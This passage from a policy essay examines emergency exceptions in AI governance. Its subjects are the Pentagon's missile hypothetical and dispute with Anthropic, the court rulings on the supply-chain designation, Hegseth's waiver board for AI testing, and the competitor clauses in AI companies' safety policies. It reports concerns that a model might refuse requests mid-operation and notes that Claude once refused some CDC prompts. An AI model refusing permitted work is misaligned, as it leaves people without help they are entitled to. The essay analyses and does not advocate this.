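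The French case shows that an exception can outlast and outgrow its original occasion without a new emergency. The first law covered events before and after the Paris Games, the second was justified by Games that would take place after it expired, and the third covered places with no event. The shop proposal is the clearest attempt at precedent creep, because it would have extended the method from terrorism to theft. But Parliament dropped it from the Ripost law, so the widening was not automatic.

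### Which safeguards bind

France has kept its ban on facial recognition, and none of the changes in the July text affects it. The end date was a weaker limit, but when Parliament used the wrong bill for the first extension, the legal permission lapsed for almost a year and legislators had to vote again. An expiry date, which the American declaration for COVID-19 devices lacked, requires those who want to continue a measure to get it renewed, although a willing majority can do this easily.

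The AI Act's strongest safeguards are the requirement for a national law and the 24-hour limit on asking a court for authorisation, because a judge can tell whether the police have complied with them. Article 46's "without undue delay" leaves far more room for argument. An authority that learns of a system weeks later would have to decide whether the delay was excusable, probably after hearing mainly from the police who caused it.

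The 2023 French law required an evaluation of the video surveillance experiment but did not make the evaluation binding or say how many false alarms or missed incidents would end the experiment. When the results were mixed, a committee cited them as a reason to stop, but Parliament extended the experiment.

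## The Pentagon's missile question to Anthropic

Lawmakers in Brussels and Paris described the emergencies they had in mind only in general terms. In Washington, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, what it would do in one particular emergency. The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic let them use it in ways it did not allow ordinary customers to, including for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court that later heard part of the dispute, describes two uses that Anthropic still prohibited for everyone: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous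 warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. Michael's question concerned the prohibition on autonomous warfare.

### Conflicting accounts of the exchange

The news site Semafor made the story public on 24 February 2026 in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). In early December 2025, Michael had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to imagine that hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could stop them. He asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, which outraged Michael.

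The Washington Post published a second version a few days later, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. In it, the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January. A defence official described Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." The Post treated this as the meeting Semafor had reported, although the dates are a month apart.

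Anthropic called the account of Amodei's answer "patently false". Its spokesman told Semafor that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have let Claude support missile defence and similar uses. According to Albergotti, Amodei said again at a meeting on 24 February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

In a later court declaration, Michael dated the exchange to a contract negotiation on 4 December 2025, where he said "Anthropic leadership" told the department it would have to "call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the company's red lines. The passage the judge quoted mentions neither missiles nor Amodei, but it makes December the more likely date. It also suggests that both sides could be partly right, since Anthropic may have offered to write missile defence into the contract and also told the department to call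 about any other exception. That is only a guess, but it would explain why each side seems so sure of its version.

### From missile defence to all lawful uses

The Pentagon was already asking for much more than missile defence. In the autumn of 2025 it had told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, as part of a new AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every AI contract include similar wording.

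The missile question supports only a small part of that demand. If Anthropic's rules had stopped the military from shooting down a missile, permitting missile defence would have fixed the problem. The question is irrelevant to the surveillance of Americans, which the clause would also have allowed wherever it was legal. The Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but still wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic replied that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind, so a promise to obey it offered little protection.

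Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until about five o'clock that Friday to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that the two threats imply opposite views of the company.

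Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws.

However, the Pentagon did not stop using Claude immediately. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and the department's chief information officer gave units up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

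### Testing the six premises

In Michael's question, the threat is known to be real. But an officer on duty would have only a sensor warning, which could be false. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight as American missiles. This uncertainty matters less here than in the torture case, because firing interceptors at a false alarm does far less harm than firing missiles back.

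An attack would also be imminent, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. But no attack was under way while Michael was negotiating the contract, and the talks went on for another three months, so Anthropic had plenty of time to decide what the contract should allow.

The third premise, the question's assumption that Claude could stop the missiles, is the weakest. Claude is a large language model, which learns patterns from vast amounts of text and other data. Neither news report explains what it would do in missile defence. Its role could range from summarizing reports for officers to choosing when to fire an interceptor, and the Pentagon would need different evidence for each task.

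For Claude to help in time, engineers would have to connect it to sensors and interceptors long before the attack, because they could not do it in half an hour. Brecher made the same point about training torturers. Preparing an AI system in advance leaves time to test it and settle the terms of its use.

Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers, which weakens the premise that there was no alternative to Claude. That premise was stronger in December, when Claude was one of very few advanced AI models on classified networks. Even then, the United States had missile defences that did not depend on Claude.

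The last premise, that the act will stay a single act, did not fit what the Pentagon wanted. An "all lawful uses" clause would apply every day, in peace and war, and to uses nobody had yet thought of.

The hypothetical shows that a ban on autonomous weapons with no exception for missile defence would be hard to justify. Allhoff argued that an imaginary case can show that much. But if Anthropic's account of its drafts is correct, the company had already accepted this exception, so the hypothetical was an argument against a position Anthropic did not hold.

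### A supplier's veto when minutes count

The Pentagon's best argument, which does not depend on what Amodei said, is that a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers to decide whether a use is permitted, and that no government should let a private supplier decide whether it may defend itself. Exceptions written in peacetime will also miss some emergencies. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a senior Pentagon official told Albergotti.

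The Pentagon could also point to a recent inquiry by an Anthropic employee, who asked the defence software company Palantir about Claude's role in American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and Amodei assured the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Even so, an officer who heard about the inquiry could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object to the next operation.

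A contract that already permits the use of AI for missile defence answers this argument in that case, because nobody has to call for permission. The parties could also agree in advance on exceptions for other emergencies where minutes count, such as an attack on a ship. They could describe these emergencies by type so that they don't have to predict every detail.

"Veto" was also a strong word for what Anthropic had. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the department's prompts to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. The restrictions existed only in the contract, so an officer who broke them to stop a missile would get Claude's help immediately, with perhaps a legal dispute afterward. This resembles Gross's proposal that officials should break a rule openly in a true emergency and answer for it later, except that the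 likely penalty is a contract claim rather than prison.

These replies leave two problems. First, a list of exceptions cannot cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, so the Pentagon's complaint is still fair in those cases, especially if Anthropic really did expect a phone call. Second, a contract does not control how a model behaves. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a refusal during an attack would do as much damage as a veto. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but a commander under attack would not have time to wait for a fix.

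But the department can discover such refusals by testing the model on the mission beforehand. It already does this with prompts that imitate the tasks it has in mind. The worry that Claude might fail at a critical moment is therefore a reason for more vetting.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress had assigned appeals under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), case number 26-1049.

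| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | No |
| Was there an emergency? | The government had shown none | The need to act quickly justified a hearing afterward |
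| Effect of skipped steps | Not harmless | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement. Lin held that an open dispute over contract terms did not make a company an adversary likely to sabotage its own product. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company.

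Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. majority, held that the 2018 law covers a supplier that restricts what its product will do, whatever the supplier's motives. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but based his decision on the restrictions it builds into Claude, which had stopped the model from performing some tasks for government users, and on the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He also gave weight to the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

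Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not persuade the majority. The majority reasoned that the department will need new versions and that Anthropic trains each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they wrote that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin had considered the same risk and noted that the department decides when to install a new version. It can therefore test each version first and keep the old one if it dislikes the result.

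Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as meaning deliberate deception because it appears next to words such as "sabotage", and she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### How urgency excused the missing notice

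The 2018 law has its own emergency exception. An agency head must normally notify a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. The agency head may "temporarily delay" these steps if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority", but must then give notice as soon as practicable. Hegseth relied on this exception, and Anthropic learned of its designation on 4 March, the day after he signed it.

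The D.C. Circuit first considered the question in April, when it refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict". NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that they also described what counts as urgent enough to shorten the procedure as a novel and difficult question.

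In September the majority held that any mistake Hegseth had made in using the exception was harmless, so they did not need to decide whether he had used it properly. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as writing that, because its challenge had now failed, Anthropic "can no longer show prejudice" from the lack of an earlier hearing. The majority also held that the need to move quickly made a later hearing constitutional.

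This is after-the-fact approval, which the EU's AI Act also allows for police, but the Act's procedure requires a court or an independent authority to judge the urgent use. Here Hegseth reconsidered his own decision, and his refusal to change it became evidence that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. An official can nearly always produce such evidence by standing firm. In the majority's defence, Anthropic did eventually see the reasons and answer them, and three judges then reviewed the outcome.

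Lin's findings on the parallel designation suggest that an earlier hearing would have caught a serious error with only a short delay. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. At a hearing, Anthropic could have explained that this was technically impossible. When it did so in court, the government stopped pressing the claim.

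It's also hard to see why the department could not wait a few days for Anthropic's answer when it could keep Claude running for up to 180 days. If the Pentagon was concerned that removing software from so many systems would take months, it could have begun preparing while it waited.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a supporting brief. They complained, as quoted in Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026), that a lawful process would have considered the risks of the two uses Anthropic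 had refused. The case was still open in November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Limits on use and the question of vetting

The dispute was about limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Nobody asked Anthropic to release an untested model, and the department and its cloud suppliers examine each new version before approving it for operations. The dispute is relevant to vetting because Anthropic based one of the limits on how it had trained and tested Claude. Amodei told the department that, given this training and testing, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

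If he was right, Claude in an autonomous weapon would be unvetted in the least obvious sense, because the reviews it had passed were for a different use. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude held the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified government work. Those reviews assess whether a company can protect secrets and whether its service is secure. They provide no evidence that a model can distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

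The limit on surveillance had a different basis. Anthropic's main objection was that the surveillance would be wrong even if Claude did it well, and no amount of testing could answer that objection. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is partly a question of reliability.

In the Northern District of California's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin described the underlying question as who decides which uses are safe. Both sides have a reasonable claim to that decision. Armed forces are responsible for testing their own weapons and know the conditions in which they will use them, while a developer knows more about how its model fails. Anthropic's warning also deserves some weight because the company was arguing against a use of its own product and risked a contract worth up to $200 million.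 But it had long campaigned for AI safety and had a reputation to protect, so it was not neutral. Neither court based its decision on whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

The D.C. ruling could make such warnings rarer. A supplier that tells the Pentagon its model is not ready for some use, and writes that limit into the contract, now risks exclusion if the Secretary considers the use essential. It can avoid that risk by keeping its doubts to itself, but military testers would then have to find the model's weaknesses without help from the people most likely to know about them.

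## The Pentagon's order to treat AI risk as if at war

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that told the armed forces to judge the risks of AI as though the country were at war. He gave no date on which they should stop. Emil Michael's missile question, which he probably asked about a month earlier, was about an attack, but the strategy does not depend on one. The Pentagon has made this standing emergency the basis of its rules on testing and buying AI.

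### The January memo

The Department of War (2026) sent the strategy to its senior leaders and commanders as a six-page memo. In it, Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". He therefore told officials to approach risk trade-offs and other matters of judgment "as if we were at war".

Hegseth also told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", but he did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. If he meant that, he was telling officials to tolerate AI that sometimes behaves in unwanted ways. In an office memo the word can also mean agreement between departments, in which case he was telling them to go ahead before every office had agreed.

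In the memo, Hegseth ordered the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Thirty days may be enough for a review, and testers could start earlier if the supplier gave them access before release. But the deadline is the same for a model that only drafts letters as for one that ranks targets, which needs more testing.

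Finally, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing, certification, contracting and hiring. In a speech at SpaceX, reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Michael's office runs the Board, so the official responsible for speeding up AI also oversees the waivers.

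The memo still allows testing, and Hegseth asked for criteria for "robust experimentation". He also ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main projects deploy AI, and measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions, but he did not ask for a count of its errors.

### A war with no end date

By writing "as if," Hegseth conceded that the country was not at war. Officials can at least ask whether a real emergency is over. Radar operators can see that no more missiles are coming, and a health secretary can end an emergency declaration, even if it takes years. But nobody can observe the end of a race that will last for the foreseeable future. Luban noticed the same problem when people described al-Qaeda itself as the ticking bomb.

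War is also unlikely to make people care less about testing. Soldiers in combat depend on their equipment, and a defect that would be a nuisance in peacetime can kill them or civilians nearby. In the earlier formula, war raises both *B*, the benefit of a system that works, and *H*, the harm done by one that fails.

In his sentence about alignment, Hegseth in effect claims that *dpB* is greater than *rcH* for military AI in general. He is probably right about a tool that summarizes travel rules, because a mistake would do little harm. For software that helps choose targets, the answer depends on how often the software fails and whether a test would reveal the failures. Officials cannot learn either of these just by comparing the United States with its rivals.

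### The case for speed

Supporters of the memo are responding to a real problem. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, identified 13 internal barriers to innovation two years before Hegseth's order. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report Michael's argument that the department historically used too little AI. They add that rival states are developing "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is part of every kind of military operation. Even Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who criticize the strategy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the barriers the Pentagon cleared away were "long overdue for removal".

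Delay can also kill people. Soldiers may die in a drone attack that a tool still in testing would have detected. Officials are more likely to face an inquiry over a system that failed than over one that arrived late, which gives them a reason to ask for one more review. A board with the power to overrule them could correct that bias.

Some barriers add little safety. Before software can run on a military network, an official must authorize it as secure enough. A second office that repeats the same check delays the software and will probably learn little. Hegseth's memo tells offices to accept each other's authorizations quickly, which is sensible in peace or war.

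However, these arguments support reforming the rules one at a time. None of them requires officials to pretend that a war has started. The department also had a faster route for genuine emergencies. Under the process described in DAU's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a commander's specific urgent need justifies the purchase.

Haste can even slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry point out that when nobody has worked out how a model fails, soldiers learn not to trust it and will work around it. Annett and Giordano, both of the National Defense University, warn that competition can reduce an institution's tolerance for "deep evaluation".

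### The older exception for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already had an emergency exception for one kind of AI, autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012, is meant to reduce the chance that these weapons will fail and attack unintended targets. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The department can waive either review or both "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

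This exception is much narrower than the January memo. It covers particular weapons, and someone has to claim an urgent need. The memo sets no such condition for the Barrier Removal Board, because its premise is that all military AI is urgent.

However, the Pentagon refused in 2023 to discuss its reviews of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders could not tell how often it used the directive's waiver. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the whole directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

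Congress has since required the Secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, under Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified, but the Secretary can add a classified annex.

The exception was still in force in mid-August 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Directives* listed the 2023 version of the directive with no changes. But President Trump had ordered a new version by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so the terms may have changed since. The duty to notify Congress also covers any successor to the directive, but if the new version drops a review altogether, officials will not need a waiver to skip it and Congress will not get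 a notice.

### The President's memorandum

Trump's order to revise the directive was part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. He told the military and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". The Pentagon must now review Directive 3000.09 every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

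A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department would do to limit the risks if a rapid revision of the directive shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment over the use of force.

The memorandum does require agencies to test and evaluate AI systems, which must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump named no office to lead this work and directed no money to it. That is a little harsh, because he gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But agencies had the same 120 days to change their purchasing rules to get new models quickly, and the memorandum doesn't require them to wait for the testing methods before buying. A planned test range for AI also depends on Congress funding it.

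### More suppliers and few overseers

On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to provide advanced AI on its most secret networks from one to eight. This partly addresses the concern behind Michael's missile question, because a single company's refusal would no longer leave commanders without AI.

But each supplier's models need testing. If each one released a new model every three months, the department would have 32 models a year to evaluate instead of four, with 30 days for each. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not expanded its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match.

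The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar shortages in the office that oversees responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

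Some of these oversight problems began before Hegseth's memo. The working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, before he took office, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials told the GAO they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. But in the memo, Hegseth told the department to move faster at a time when most of these oversight posts were empty.

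Even so, the department has struggled to move quickly. Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from drone swarms to AI agents for planning battles, and set a July deadline, six months away, for first results. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not said how the projects stood.

In his SpaceX speech, Hegseth had also promised that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil, the department's AI website, by the end of January. Officials announced its arrival on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The department has not explained the delays, so outsiders cannot tell whether the main cause was careful testing, contract problems or something else.

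The public has also lost a source of information about weapons. By August 2026, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office had removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that informing the public about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons is one of the office's most important functions. The Pentagon says its cuts to the office will save money. The reports covered all kinds of weapons, and their removal does not mean the tests have stopped.

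### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States fought an actual war in 2026, Operation Epic Fury against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A book on Project Maven that Kane and Chaudhry cite puts the program's later speed at 5,000 targets in a single day.

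A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this does not show that anyone rushed, because many analysts can work at once. If a proper check takes an hour, a thousand targets would need 125 people working eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would need 625. The published figures do not include how many people checked the targets, how long they took or how many of the AI's suggestions they rejected.

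The figures also don't include any investigated errors. If a strike hit the wrong building, the cause might be old intelligence, a mistyped coordinate, a commander's decision, a faulty weapon or the AI. Officers' use of Claude would not show which of these was the cause, so investigators would have to trace how that building got onto the list. Kane and Chaudhry do warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. They think these models encourage it by presenting precise coordinates and ranked targets in fluent prose.

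The campaign also gives little support to Hegseth's waivers. The Pentagon had adopted both Maven and Claude before January, so their speed in Iran does not show that waiving tests made the military faster.

Directive 3000.09 may not have helped much either. Its senior reviews are for autonomous weapons and probably don't cover software that suggests targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

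### Who keeps track of the waivers

A temporary exception can easily become permanent if nobody outside the office that granted it knows it exists. The three waiver powers differ greatly in this respect.

| Waiver | Condition | Who must be told | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 | Urgent military need | Congressional defence committees, within 30 days | No maximum in the notice law, but the notice must give an expected duration |
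| Barrier Removal Board | None set in the January memo | Nobody, under the memo | None in the memo |
| NSPM-11 exceptions for companies that repeatedly act against its policies | Necessary for national security | Two White House advisers, within 30 days | One year |

The exceptions in the last row let agencies keep working with companies whose contracts they would otherwise have to end. Trump therefore put stricter limits on buying from a disfavoured company than Hegseth put on skipping a test. The Board may keep records under its own rules, but the January memo does not require it to count its waivers, publish them or end them.

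The Pentagon has shown that it can publish a count of its waivers from the federal rules on managing AI risks. In its *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), it said that it had none to report and that its chief AI officer did not plan to issue any for the time being.

Congress will hear about the Board's decisions only if they involve autonomous weapons, and perhaps not even then. The law covers waivers "under" Directive 3000.09, and a department lawyer could argue that when the Board waives one of the directive's reviews, it acts under the January memo instead.

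Critics in procurement law object that by calling testing a "blocker", the Secretary makes it an exception that testers have to argue for. Previously, anyone who wanted to skip testing had to explain why. The memo's demand for contracts that allow "any lawful use" also leaves the government to manage risks that a supplier's own restrictions might have reduced. Officials now have more power to waive checks, while retirements, buyouts and job cuts are leaving them with fewer experienced contracting staff to tell them which checks matter.

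The Board cannot waive a statute, so Congress can protect a test by writing it into law. Congress has begun to set some requirements. The 2026 defence act created a committee of senior officials to decide how the Pentagon should evaluate AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

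Broad waiver powers also exist outside the military. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security adopted an AI policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). Federal agencies could already waive some AI rules in 2024, so the department did not necessarily copy the Pentagon.

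## Emergency and competitor clauses in AI companies' safety policies

Like the Pentagon, the companies that build the most capable AI models can waive rules they wrote for themselves. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are largely voluntary, set the protections a model needs once it has dangerous abilities. The companies have also written down when they might relax these requirements, at first for an emergency and later for competition.

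### The rogue-state clause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the protections for their level.

The policy contained one emergency exception. Anthropic wrote that it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and if AI could help with the defence. It would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible.

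This is close to a ticking-bomb case, but the clause did not require Anthropic to show that nothing else would work, and it did not say when the restrictions would return. Anthropic had to consult governments but did not need their agreement. The clause was still narrow, because loosening the restrictions had to help stop the catastrophe.

In the same document, Anthropic rejected ordinary competition as an excuse. It measured a model's risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' models from the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from rivals' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

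### From a rogue state to any rival

Thirteen months later Anthropic took nearly the opposite position. In its passage on changing the policy, the October 2024 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the rogue-state clause with a footnote about competitors. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If Anthropic did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

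The two clauses rest on different reasoning. In the rogue-state case, Anthropic would loosen its rules to help stop someone else's dangerous project. In the competitor case, the rival's model stays as dangerous as before, and Anthropic argues only that a second dangerous model adds little risk.

A rogue state on the verge of causing a global catastrophe would be rare, and governments could confirm the threat. Competition is constant, and one careless rival is enough to trigger the competitor clause. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping comparable safeguards over the next year. If their decisions are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will not. Even at 95 per cent each, the chance is 23 per cent. The company also has a stronger commercial motive to loosen its rules in response to a rival than in response to a rogue state.

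### The February 2026 rewrite

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic replaced it with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

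Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its policy, Anthropic described a collective action problem in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, leaving the world less safe.

The version of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no rogue-state clause. It does say how Anthropic would respond to competitors once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

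- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.

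Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival. In that case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, and it had already clarified in April that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit. It also promises to keep its existing protections against helping amateurs make biological and chemical weapons, whatever its rivals do.

Pausing is therefore no longer Anthropic's default, as it was in 2023, when the company needed a compelling case to loosen its rules. Now it is committed to a delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack the information. A delay under the first commitment can also end that commitment by giving rivals time to catch up.

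In exchange, Anthropic added a procedure for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models are less worrying given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. If it relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a report that compares it with its competitors and describes what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also advises on changes to the policy, must approve the report. This is a stronger check than the usual approval by the chief executive and one other officer.

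These commitments may soon matter, because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from current ones.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions:

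1. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

A group of internal safety leaders reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Under the third condition, the company therefore assesses the effect of a change it wants to make. Outsiders can more easily check the second and fourth conditions, though comparing safeguards would require detailed information about both companies.

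Critics objected to the clause immediately. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released one. OpenAI uses "critical" for abilities that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm, so the clause could apply to the most dangerous models it expects to build. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

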